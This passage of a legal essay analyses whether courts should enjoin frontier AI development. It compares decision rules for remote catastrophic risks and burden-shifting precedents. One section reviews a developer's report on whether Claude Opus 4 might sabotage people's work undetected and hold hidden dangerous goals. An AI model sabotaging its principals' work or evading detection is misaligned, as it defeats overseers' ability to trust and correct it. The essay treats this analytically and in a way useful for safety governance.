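Karpf adds that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. A freeze on all five defendants would probably hurt the leader least, because its closest American competitors could not catch up. The judge should therefore not use Anthropic's willingness to slow down to gauge how much a halt would harm Meta.

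### Whose view of the public interest counts

In *Winter*, the Supreme Court deferred to senior Navy officers who had sworn that realistic sonar training was essential. AI companies can also point to military uses. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight of them to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

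But courts owe that deference to the officials responsible for defence, not to companies that sell to them. The Justice Department may state the federal government's interests even in a state court. An officer's sworn statement that a halt would damage a particular project should carry far more weight than a company's general remarks about China. The judge would still have to weigh it against other interests, since Roberts wrote that "military interests do not always trump other considerations". She could exempt military work from the halt, although Bostrom warns that this might push AI towards destructive uses and away from public oversight.

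In May President Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else, Newsday reported. In late September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). A judge can consider this general policy, but it is much less specific than the Navy's evidence about sonar, and a voluntary accord does not excuse a company from obeying state law.

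A statute, unlike a policy, can settle where the public interest lies. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had almost finished a dam that would have destroyed the only known habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction against completing the dam, although Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. Congress had already put the survival of species first in the Endangered Species Act, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that judges had no authority to make "such fine utilitarian calculations".

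No legislature has ranked preventing AI catastrophes above developing AI. If one had, a judge could follow that ranking instead of making her own. Florida can use the case for its narrower requests, because the law on children's data already puts privacy ahead of a company's revenue. But courts do not always halt an activity that violates a statute. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had fired weapons into the waters off Puerto Rico without a pollution permit, and the Supreme Court held that a judge could order it to apply for one without stopping the weapons training.

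Congress has passed no law on frontier development, and both sides will try to use that. The companies can argue that Congress has watched the industry for years and chosen not to interfere, while the plaintiffs can argue that it is merely slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which the plaintiffs can quote, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

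Congress's silence is weak evidence for either side, since Congress may fail to act because it is divided, busy or content. In *TVA*, Congress had kept funding the dam after it passed the Endangered Species Act, and the Court refused to read that funding as an exemption. Congress passed an explicit exemption in 1979, and the agency finished the dam. Congress can likewise correct a judge who wrongly halts AI development, but it cannot correct a judge's refusal to order a halt if that refusal ends in extinction.

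A judge should not enforce a bill that has not passed, because it has no legal force, but the bill may still affect how long an order should last. ABC News reported that Democrats won back Congress in November and stress the need to regulate AI. An order that expires after the new Congress has had time to act would leave more of the decision to legislators than one that lasts until trial.

A state judge also has to decide whose harms to count, and she should use the same population for the harms of a halt as for the harms of a catastrophe. If she counts deaths in India from a catastrophe, she also has to count Indian patients who would wait longer for a cure because of a halt. If she counts only harms to Floridians, she also leaves out most of OpenAI's lost revenue.

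## Standards that change how harms are compared

A judge who decides whose harms to count also limits how large a claimed catastrophe can be. This limit could keep an enormous alleged loss from deciding a motion by itself. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed other rules that could do the same, mostly for use by individuals and regulators.

### Four test cases

A rule can give a sensible result in one case and an absurd result in another, so it helps to test each rule on the same four cases. In all four, the plaintiff counts future generations and claims that extinction would be a million times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Those deaths come to about $112,000 trillion at the official US value per life.

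- The collider: an order would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion and cost $900 million. The plaintiff has an even chance of winning at trial.
- The tram: a man says that a city's new tram line will end the world, but he can't say how. The judge doesn't like to call anything impossible, so she puts the chance at one in a trillion. Delay would cost the city $5 million, and because it skipped a permit, he too has an even chance of winning.
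- The AI motion: the plaintiffs rely on real incidents and on experts' concern. A one-year halt would lower the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points and cost $1 trillion, and the plaintiffs have a 20 percent chance of winning.
- The plague defence: in the same AI case, the company offers evidence that only stronger models could stop an engineered plague, so that a halt would itself raise the chance of extinction by 0.1 points.

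| Rule | Collider | Tram | AI motion | Plague defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the plaintiff's figure | Grant | Grant | Grant | Refuse |
| Count only people now alive | Refuse | Refuse | Grant | Refuse |
| Ignore chances below one in 144,768 | Refuse | Refuse | Grant | Refuse |
| Choose the least bad worst outcome | Grant | Grant | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minimise the greatest regret | Grant | Grant | Grant | Refuse, barely |
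| Keep options open | Short delay at most | Refuse | Depends on what a year would teach | Depends on which loss is permanent |

A judge who accepts the plaintiff's figure has to stop the tram, because even one trillionth of the alleged loss is $112 billion, far more than the city's $5 million. Any replacement standard should at least avoid this result.

### Counting only people now alive

The simplest fix is for the judge to cap the loss by counting every living person the catastrophe would kill and nobody who might be born later. The plaintiff can then no longer respond to a low probability by claiming a larger loss, as the mugger does in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging.

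With the cap, the collider order prevents an expected loss of $112 million but costs $900 million, so she refuses it. The tram order prevents an expected loss of $112,000. The AI order is still worth granting by a wide margin, because its plaintiffs could win without counting harm to future generations. Against the plague defence, she compares 20 percent of 0.25 points (0.05) with 80 percent of 0.1 points (0.08) and refuses the order.

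These results depend on where she sets the cap. If she also counted a little more than seven future people for each person alive, she would have to stop the collider, and with about 44 she would have to stop the tram too. Such a cap therefore works best with a requirement that the plaintiff explain how the harm would happen. The tram case should fail that requirement however many future people she counts.

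The strongest objection to the cap is that it leaves out most of what people fear about extinction. Suppose a chemical would painlessly make everyone on Earth sterile. Nobody alive would die of it, so a judge who counted only deaths among the living would count the end of humanity as no loss. She could count the grief of people who wanted children, but that grief does not seem to be the main reason extinction would be bad. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, raise a more general doubt about limits on how bad things can get. They observe that further years of miserable life do not seem to become less bad because many others came before them. This criticism applies less to the cap than to most limits, since the cap counts every living person in full.

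### Ignoring very small chances

A judge could instead set a minimum probability and disregard any claimed harm less likely than that, however large. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this approach for decisions in general in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who always decide by multiplying probabilities by stakes will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and near death for no good reason.

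Part of Monton's defence is that people only live once. The usual argument for multiplying probabilities by stakes is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. A person doesn't live long enough to expect a one-in-a-trillion bet to succeed, so the average gives them no reason to take it. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that this may hold for someone planning their own life, but how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and over that many decisions, long shots do eventually succeed.

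Courts look more like Wilkinson's crowd than Monton's individual, because they decide thousands of motions a year. But losses average out over many decisions only if someone is left to collect the later gains, and no one would be left after an extinction. Neither argument settles how a court should treat the possibility of extinction.

Using a floor also requires choosing a number. The interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes several proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that sensible people ignore. Condorcet, reasoning similarly, chose one in 144,768. Monton suggested one in 2 quadrillion, and thinks the right floor can reasonably differ from person to person.

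Under Condorcet's probability floor, the judge ignores the collider and tram claims but still has to weigh the AI motion and the plague defence. Under Monton's, she has to weigh all four, so even the man in the tram case wins if she also accepts his figure for the loss.

The cap and Condorcet's floor give the same rulings in all four cases, but a small change in the evidence about the collider would make their rulings differ. In the earlier example, the risk rose to one in 10 million once a judge allowed for mistakes in the physicists' safety argument. At that risk, she would grant the order under the cap, because the expected loss would be about $11 billion, but would still refuse it under the floor.

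The main objection to a floor is that risks below it can add up to a large one. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each plan an experiment with a one-in-200,000 chance of killing everyone. Neighbours sue each laboratory separately, and 1,000 judges using Condorcet's floor each refuse an injunction. Together they have allowed a risk of about 0.5 percent, or some 41 million expected deaths. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives a similar example, in which many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting an approaching asteroid. If every operator ignores that chance, none of them will fire at the asteroid.

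A lawyer can also bring a risk below the floor by dividing it into smaller ones. A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years is about one in 880,000 for any given hour, well below Condorcet's figure. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that rules of this kind inevitably depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, gives an extreme example in which someone offers you a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous limit. The game is plainly worth playing, but each result is so unlikely that you would ignore it under a simple floor.

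Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. The judge ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. Extinction at two o'clock and extinction at three are about equally bad, so she counts them together, and slicing the risk by the hour doesn't make her ignore it. She would still let the 1,000 laboratories go ahead if she heard each case separately. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise floor, including this one, either lets tiny chances dominate or produces circular preferences.

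A floor based on evidence is easier to defend. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes a low chance that is a fact about the world from a low degree of belief that reflects uncertainty about how the world works. A lottery ticket has a known chance of one in 100 million, and a judge who ignored it would be wrong about the lottery. In the tram man's case, the judge made up the figure of one in a trillion because she had no evidence. She can disregard it for that reason without disregarding a well-measured risk of the same size. The German court's demand for a coherent causal account works in much the same way.

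### Avoiding the worst outcome

Some people think the judge should stop estimating probabilities when nobody knows them. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The usual proposal is maximin, under which the judge chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Under maximin, the judge would stop the collider and the tram but deny the AI motion. Developers outside the order could still cause extinction, so that is the worst outcome whether she grants the order or not, and granting it adds a $1 trillion cost. Although maximin sounds like the most cautious rule, it can help the plaintiffs only if their order would remove the danger completely. Even the collider order meets that condition only if she considers just the danger the plaintiff alleges, since an asteroid could also kill everyone.

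Few people defend maximin without conditions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out a version that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built from the work of John Rawls. Gardiner would use it only where

- nobody has reliable information about the probabilities;
- the people choosing care little about what they would give up by playing safe;
- the alternative has an outcome they could hardly accept;
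- the threat is credible.

The tram claim fails the credibility requirement. The collider claim could pass, because a judge persuaded by the white dwarf evidence would call the threat unrealistic, but one troubled by the unanswered argument about smaller black holes might not. If she found the threat credible, people could arguably wait another year to learn about particles without much pain. The AI motion fails because the public would lose far more than that. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

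Sunstein has two serious criticisms of the rule. If playing safe means giving up almost nothing, people hardly need a theory to justify it, and if it means giving up a great deal, Gardiner's conditions aren't met. Precaution can also create uncertain dangers. Suppose an order bound every AI developer in the world and so removed the danger from AI. Under the plague defence, granting it might also end in extinction, so a judge who had to avoid any option that might end in extinction could neither grant the order nor refuse it. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive in a few special conditions.

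Judging what is credible has also proved hard. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for the rule, and the political theorist Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

Uncertainty is rarely complete, however. When experts can give a range, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, in which the judge checks whether the whole range falls on one side of the threshold. In the AI motion, the order was worth granting if the ten-year risk of extinction exceeded about 0.14 percent. If every credible witness put the risk between 1 and 25 percent, the judge could grant it without deciding who was right. If credible estimates ran from 0.01 to 25 percent, she would still have to decide which to accept. Break-even analysis uses the probabilities that maximin ignores, and it requires much less precision than settling on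 a single estimate.

### Minimising regret

A judge could also choose the ruling whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the loss her ruling causes minus the loss the better ruling would have caused, judged once the truth is known. The table shows the regrets for the AI case in trillions of dollars, with the loss capped at the deaths of everyone now alive.

| What turns out to be true | Loss if she grants | Loss if she refuses | Regret of granting | Regret of refusing |
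|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the order would prevent extinction | 1 | 112,000 | 0 | 111,999 |
| No catastrophe happens either way | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The order itself would cause extinction | 112,001 | 0 | 112,001 | 0 |

In the AI motion without the plague defence, only the top two rows matter. The most the judge could regret is $1 trillion if she grants the order and $111,999 trillion if she refuses, so she grants it. Under the regret rule, unlike maximin, the plaintiffs don't lose merely because rivals might cause extinction anyway, since her ruling would make little difference if they did.

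Adding the plague defence reverses the result. The possible regret from granting the injunction becomes $112,001 trillion, which is $2 trillion more than from refusing it, so a difference of less than 0.002 percent decides the motion. Probabilities don't affect the result. The company would still win if its plague claim had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, and the tram man wins because his worst regret is far larger than the city's.

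Lawyers could also manipulate the rule by asking for orders they don't want. Suppose refusing to halt a model would cost $13 billion if it is dangerous and nothing if it is safe, while a halt would cost $5 billion if it is dangerous and $10 billion if it is safe. The greatest regret is $8 billion for refusing and $10 billion for halting, so the judge refuses. The plaintiff then adds a request that the company destroy the model, which would cost nothing if it is dangerous and $30 billion if it is safe. Refusing now carries a possible regret of $13 billion, because destruction would have avoided the whole loss. The greatest regret for halting is still $10 billion, so the judge must order the halt, although nobody has learned anything new about its effects.

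The judge can fix both problems by multiplying each regret by its probability. Expected regret then ranks the options in the same order as expected loss, so this method is equivalent to Posner's formula. She can still use the table to make each side say what it thinks would happen after a wrong ruling.

### Keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that someone who expects to learn more later should count an extra cost against any step that can't be reversed. Suppose a factory would earn $10 billion over its life but has a 1 percent chance of poisoning a region, at a cost of $500 billion. Opening it now is worth 0.99 × $10 billion − 0.01 × $500 billion, or $4.9 billion, so a judge who considered only today's choice would let it open. Now suppose a one-year test would show whether the factory is safe, but the delay would lose $1 billion in earnings.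 Because the factory would open only if it passed, waiting is worth 0.99 × $9 billion, or about $8.9 billion, which makes the chance to decide with better information worth about $4 billion.

That value disappears if nobody learns anything during the delay. Without a useful test, the judge would face the same 1 percent risk a year later, and the delay would have cost $1 billion. The rule therefore doesn't help the tram man, because he can't name any observation that would settle his claim. The collider's defenders had answered another objection within three weeks, so a short delay might have been worthwhile while CERN answered the argument about smaller black holes, though a year would probably have been too long.

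Sunstein brought the idea into law in a 2006 article on irreversible harm. He proposed that regulators sometimes pay to keep the option of preventing such a harm later, but warned that precautions can also cause irreversible losses. His 2024 essay notes that time can turn ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into measurable risk, although delay may lead to deaths.

Both sides of the AI case can argue that their harm would be irreversible. Nobody can recall all the copies of a dangerous model once a company publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, and a company that stops for a year may not regain its lead. The length of the halt probably matters most. OpenAI's own pause lasted less than two weeks, so a halt of that length is reversible for a large developer. The longer an order lasts, the stronger the plaintiffs' evidence should have to be that someone will use the time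 to learn something that could change the ruling.

The objection to relying on option value alone is that it gives the judge a reason to wait but no way to work out how much waiting is worth. In the factory example, she needed the 1 percent and $500 billion figures before she could calculate anything. In the plague defence, both possible extinctions are irreversible, so she has to go back to comparing their probabilities.

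### Why every rule has a cost

The cap and the floor both stop a plaintiff from making up for a low probability by claiming more victims. Beckstead and Thomas show that this restriction has a drawback, as does every alternative, though it seems sensible in the tram case.

In one thought experiment, a person on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a percent, so each looks like a clear improvement. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

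Any rule for comparing such tickets must do one of three unattractive things:

- If it is reckless, it accepts that a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize is better than any sure thing.
- If it is timid, it rejects some trade along the way, so that at that point no prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in probability.
- If it is non-transitive, it can rank each ticket above the one before without ranking the last above the first.

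Unless the rule is timid, there is always another trade worth making, and enough small reductions will bring the probability as close to zero as anyone likes. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the rule is reckless.

A judge would face the same chain of choices if she could issue only one of several orders. The first would certainly save 1,000 people, the second would save 10,000 with probability 0.999, and each later order would save ten times as many as the one before, with a slightly lower probability. If she always prefers the next order, she will eventually let the 1,000 people die for a chance of saving far more, even though that chance is so small that she would normally treat it as zero.

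Non-transitivity is probably the worst drawback for a court. If a judge prefers a full halt to a partial one, a partial halt to no order, and no order to a full halt, the lawyers can decide the case by choosing which two options she compares first.

Timidity is more tolerable, but Beckstead and Thomas give a strong argument against it. A raffle has a 10 percent chance of triggering a device that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the device to save 10,000, but with a 1 percent chance that it fails when triggered and saves only 999. Almost anyone would accept. The engineer then offers to multiply the larger number by ten again and reduce the number saved after a failure by one. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and a failure saves nobody. Every change looked like an improvement, yet a timid rule can rank the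 original raffle at least as high as the final one.

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, and defends it even where the result looks absurd. In his main example, $2,000 would certainly save one person from malaria, or could fund research with a minuscule chance of eventually creating infinitely many happy lives. He thinks the research is the better choice. His reasons don't depend on simply assuming that everyone should multiply probabilities by values:

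- People's instincts about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a one-in-100 chance of being false as on one with a one-in-a-million chance.
- Someone who rejects fanaticism has to let distant events that their choice can't affect, even in ancient Egypt, change which choice is better.
- They may also have to refuse to rank two options in the way they already know they would if they learned more.

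Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, answers that fanaticism would in practice commit people to chasing tiny differences in the chance of infinite value, because nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible. The essay *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to the paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that people may stop using when it gives bad results. This is harder for a judge, because she has to give reasons and apply them to the next plaintiff. If she stops using a formula when the numbers get too large, she needs a rule for how large is too large, such as a cap.

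Wilkinson may be right about the ethics of giving to charity and still be wrong about courts. In court, a plaintiff gains by exaggerating the harm it claims, and so does a company that warns of a plague, whereas a donor comparing malaria nets with speculative research faces no opponent with that incentive. If courts announced that a large enough claimed harm would win at any probability, lawyers would allege larger harms. Timidity will sometimes make a court undervalue a real but remote danger to future generations, but it seems better for a court than recklessness, which would let anyone stop a tram by alleging a large enough harm.

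### What a trial judge could adopt now

A trial judge could adopt the cap without waiting for a higher court. Weighing the harms includes deciding how large each one is and who suffers it, and appeals courts usually leave that to her unless she abuses her discretion. No general rule of injunction law requires her to count people who may never be born, but a statute might. Congress wrote in NEPA, for example, that each generation holds the environment in trust for those that follow. If a statute did require her to count them, she would need a higher cap, though she could still set it herself.

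She could also disregard a claim with no causal mechanism, as the rules on evidence already allow. But in federal court, the requirement that irreparable harm be "likely" already excludes far more claims than a fixed numerical floor at Condorcet's figure would. In California, an appeals court or the legislature would have to set the number for it to bind other judges.

The nearest precedent for such a number is the benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Four Supreme Court justices said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. They were interpreting a workplace safety statute and thinking of the risk to one person. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction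 means about eight expected deaths, which a judge shouldn't dismiss so quickly. Johnson notes that the justices also let the agency risk erring on the side of overprotection when interpreting uncertain cancer data.

Maximin and the plain regret rule would need a statute, or at least a decision by a state's highest court, because both ignore how likely the harm is. The federal test forbids ignoring likelihood, and California judges consider it when they compare the interim harms. A legislature could impose something close to maximin for one kind of danger, as Congress did for endangered species when it told agencies not to cause extinctions. The break-even method and probability-weighted regret need no new law, because both are ways of weighing harms, which courts already do.

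Option value fits existing law well, since preliminary injunctions are meant to keep a useful final judgment possible. Any judge with power to weigh harms could ask what the parties would learn before trial and which losses would be permanent by then. These rules would matter less in Florida, where the balance of hardships isn't a separate part of the test. A judge there could use them only when considering the public interest, and only after the state had shown that it would probably win.

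## Standards that change who must prove what

A cap on the claimed loss stops a plaintiff from winning by naming a larger number, but the judge must still estimate a probability and may never have an estimate she trusts. Some scholars and courts have kept the comparison of harms as it is and changed other parts of the decision: what the judge examines, how much proof she requires, which side must provide it, or whether she should decide at all. The table applies these standards to the same four test cases.

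| Standard | Collider | Tram | AI motion | Plague defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine how the defendant reached its safety claim | Could go either way | Refuse | Depends on the company's records | Examine the plague claim too |
| Demand less proof as the harm grows, with the loss capped at people now alive | Refuse | Refuse | Grant | Refuse |
| Make the defendant prove safety once there is a plausible threat | Probably refuse | Refuse | Grant in some form | No clear answer |
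| Leave the decision to legislatures and agencies | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

### Judging the people behind a safety claim

Johnson thought that a judge who cannot check the physics can still assess whether the physicists are reliable. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam that had damaged the shuttle. A judge without engineering training can notice that managers favoured evidence supporting what they hoped was true. Johnson asked judges to look for four sources of error in a safety claim, and thought that any one of them could justify an injunction.

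The theory may be wrong. Johnson would trust a theory less if it is new or if scientists are still publishing papers for and against it. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, other theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN later switched its safety argument from black hole evaporation to evidence from white dwarfs, which was another sign that the theory was unsettled.

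Scientists can also make mistakes while applying a sound theory. In 1954 American weapons scientists predicted a five-megaton explosion and got fifteen megatons, because their model left out how one form of lithium would react. The judge should therefore ask how many assumptions an argument needs and how much of it depends on the same data. For example, CERN's defenders cited observations from a single 2007 paper for five of the eight white dwarfs.

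Honest people in a group can persuade one another that nothing is wrong. Johnson checked CERN for the conditions that psychologists associate with this problem, known as groupthink: a close community, leaders who already prefer one answer, and little contact with outsiders. He thought CERN looked highly vulnerable to it. In his 2017 chapter, Johnson recounts that John Ellis, who co-wrote CERN's 2008 safety report, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion".

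The last source of error is self-interest. Johnson imagined a drug company that declared its product safe because five employees said so, relying on work by one employee and one scientist who was about to visit the company. He thought this would be a scandal, and CERN assessed the collider in roughly the same way. CERN's chief science officer also said that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small.

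In 2017 Johnson added two checks for judges. The first is to give more credit to a simple argument, because a long chain of reasoning gives bias more chances to affect the result. The second is to compare what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes "essentially nonexistent", but when she wrote about the financial crisis, she said that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest.

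All this helps a judge decide how far to trust an assurance of safety, but not how dangerous the collider is. In the formula that Ord and colleagues proposed, it affects P(not A), the chance that the safety argument is flawed, but not the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Suppose that what she learns about CERN raises her estimate of a flaw from one in 1,000 to one in 10. She should then stop the collider if the risk of catastrophe given a flawed argument is above about one in 14 million, rather than one in 140,000. She still has no evidence of what that risk is. Johnson found CERN's position unpromising but did not say whether a court should stop the collider. He wanted a judge to decide after hearing testimony.

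Letting any single weakness justify an injunction seems too generous to plaintiffs. Almost every large project has interested experts, a deadline and a complicated safety argument. Johnson warned against distrusting science in general, since that would halt any experiment someone challenged, but a plaintiff could find one of his four weaknesses nearly everywhere. His standard does work for the tram, because engineers have understood trams for more than a century and the city's wish to build the line doesn't make the engineers' short safety argument false.

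### Reviewing an AI developer's safety report

Anthropic's October 2025 report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work is a good document for testing these standards. The company argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage undetected.

Nobody has a settled theory of how a trained network acquires goals, so the first claim deserves limited confidence. The claim about skill is better supported because it rests largely on what the model failed to do in tests, but it goes out of date faster. Anthropic may need a different argument for later models, which write out less of their reasoning, just as CERN had to replace its argument about evaporation.

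Testers also make mistakes. The AI Security Institute, for example, accidentally made one test impossible to solve. But outsiders with access to a model can repeat a software test much more easily than they can recheck the magnetic field of a white dwarf.

The evidence about culture is also mixed. Developers compete to release models first, and Johnson saw similar schedule pressure in the *Columbia* disaster. But AI researchers criticise their employers in public, whereas Johnson suspected that physicists with doubts kept quiet. A resignation may mean that a company tolerates dissent or that the dissenter lost the argument within the company. Internal messages would help the judge tell which, especially if they showed that managers had relaxed a safety threshold after a model failed to meet it.

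Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. It showed the report to METR, an independent research group, which agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. However, Anthropic chose the reviewer itself. Anthropic also admitted that some risk remained, which was more candid than CERN's "no conceivable danger". The judge could apply Johnson's consistency check by comparing the company's evidence in court with its warnings to investors.

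A judge might reasonably trust the report about Claude Opus 4 and still learn little about the models an injunction would stop, because nobody has built them yet. Johnson expected judges to learn about groupthink and bias through discovery, but most discovery happens after the ruling on a preliminary injunction. To learn about them in time, the judge would need to order the company to hand over drafts and test records and make a few witnesses available before the hearing.

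### Demanding less proof when more is at stake

In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a divorce case about alleged adultery, the High Court of Australia said that a judge should consider the gravity of a finding before being satisfied that the allegation is true. Stratton (2019) argues that later courts have wrongly assumed that serious allegations are unlikely and have given too little weight to the harm of wrongly rejecting one. Because courts read *Briginshaw* as setting a fixed standard of proof, they cannot properly allow for consequences that are improbable but grave, so Stratton proposes a variable standard instead.

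One way to set such a standard is to find the probability at which the two errors cost the same. If C is the cost of acting wrongly and L is the loss from wrongly failing to act, the judge should act when the probability is above

C ÷ (C + L)

For the theatre, the threshold is $360,000 ÷ $3,360,000, or about 11 percent, as found earlier. For the tram, it is about one in 22 billion if the loss is the death of everyone now alive, so a one-in-a-trillion chance is too low. But if the man also counts future generations, he wins. This variable standard restates Posner's comparison of errors, and it needs the same cap on the loss.

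### Shifting the burden in *Telstra*

Burden shifting requires the defendant to prove safety once the plaintiff has shown a credible threat. Environmental lawyers associate it with the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious harm. One of the fullest judicial accounts of the principle comes from a Sydney case over two mobile-phone antennas on the roof of a recreation club.

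The local council had refused to let the phone company Telstra install them because residents feared the radiation. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales. In *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), Chief Judge Brian Preston held that two conditions must be met before the burden shifts:

- there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage;
- there is considerable scientific uncertainty about that damage.

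*The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (Preston, 2017) later explained and defended the test. The uncertainty must be scientific, so speculation doesn't qualify, but an unproven theory can if its supporters developed it rigorously and at least a minority of the scientific community accepts it. Once both of the test's conditions hold, the decision-maker must assume that the damage will happen unless the developer shows that the threat is absent or negligible.

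The residents' objections did not shift the burden of proof to Telstra, because Preston found no evidence of a serious threat. According to Bateman and Cashmere (2006), in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*, the court accepted expert evidence that the radiation "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect", while the council relied mainly on objections from people without expertise.

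Even after the burden of proof shifts, precautionary measures must be proportionate to the threat. The decision-maker should not aim for zero risk, and the assumed damage is only one factor in the decision. Estcourt (2018), in *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*, quotes an earlier judge's view that the approach "does dictate caution, but it does not dictate inaction".

The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel criticised the test because she thought a community could rationally take precautions against a danger that scientists had not shown to be plausible. Preston replied that the only precaution against an implausible threat would be a blanket ban whenever somebody alleged one. The tram case supports him, since the man might well persuade his neighbours.

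Peel also objected to assuming that the damage will happen. She wanted decision-makers to weigh the consequences of each option by their risk. Preston answered that the principle would have no effect if nothing followed from meeting its conditions, and that other factors could still outweigh the assumed damage. His answer may work for a wetland, but Peel has the better argument about extinction. The order in the AI motion removes only 0.25 percentage points of risk. A judge who assumed that extinction was certain without the order, and that the order would prevent it, would overstate the benefit by a factor of 400. The company's $1 trillion loss could not outweigh that, however carefully the judge applied the proportionality test.

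The collider's opponents might have met both conditions by relying on Plaga, although he had little support among physicists. CERN could then have used the white dwarfs to show that the risk was negligible, except perhaps for the smaller black holes. This rule can't decide a case that involves the plague defence, because each side can describe a plausible threat that the other can't disprove.

*Telstra* also concerned planning permission under a statute, not an injunction, and Australian judges have since disagreed about the precautionary principle. According to Maddocks' *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle* (2023), two of three federal appeal judges in a 2023 case about a ring road treated the principle as guidance on handling evidence and held that it did not strictly apply to a decision to approve a project.

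### British beef and southern tuna

Courts have also ruled on interim requests where the science was uncertain. In March 1996 a British government advisory committee reported ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and said exposure to mad-cow disease was the most likely explanation. The European Commission banned exports of British beef within days. Britain asked the European Court of Justice to suspend the ban while it decided whether the ban was lawful (Case C-180/96 R).

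As the applicant, Britain had to show that it had an arguable case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm without a suspension, and that the balance of interests favoured it. The Commission did not have to prove that British beef was killing people. The court refused to suspend the ban in July 1996. It accepted that the ban could do economic harm that would be hard to repair, but held that this could not outweigh serious harm to public health.

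An AI plaintiff can cite the weight that the court gave to health, but in that case a regulator had already imposed the ban, and Britain was asking the court to disturb it. In Florida and California, no regulator has halted frontier AI, so the plaintiffs are asking for a change.

Australia and New Zealand were in a position similar to that of plaintiffs seeking to halt AI development when, in 1999, they asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. They had to show that the court of arbitration that would hear the dispute probably had jurisdiction, and that they urgently needed an order before it heard the case, either to preserve their rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. All three countries agreed that the stock was at its lowest level in history, but they disagreed about whether Japan's programme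 endangered its recovery.

The tribunal said that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but it told the countries to act with "prudence and caution" and ordered all three to keep to the catch limits they had last agreed, including 6,065 tonnes a year for Japan. It also required Japan to count any experimental catch against its limit unless the others consented. A year later, the arbitrators found that they had no jurisdiction and revoked the order.

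The tuna order worked as a compromise because the parties already had catch limits to return to and agreed that the stock was in trouble. The order also bound the applicants, so they could not catch the fish that Japan gave up. AI developers have no agreed limits, and a judge in San Francisco can't bind their foreign competitors.

### What American judges can shift

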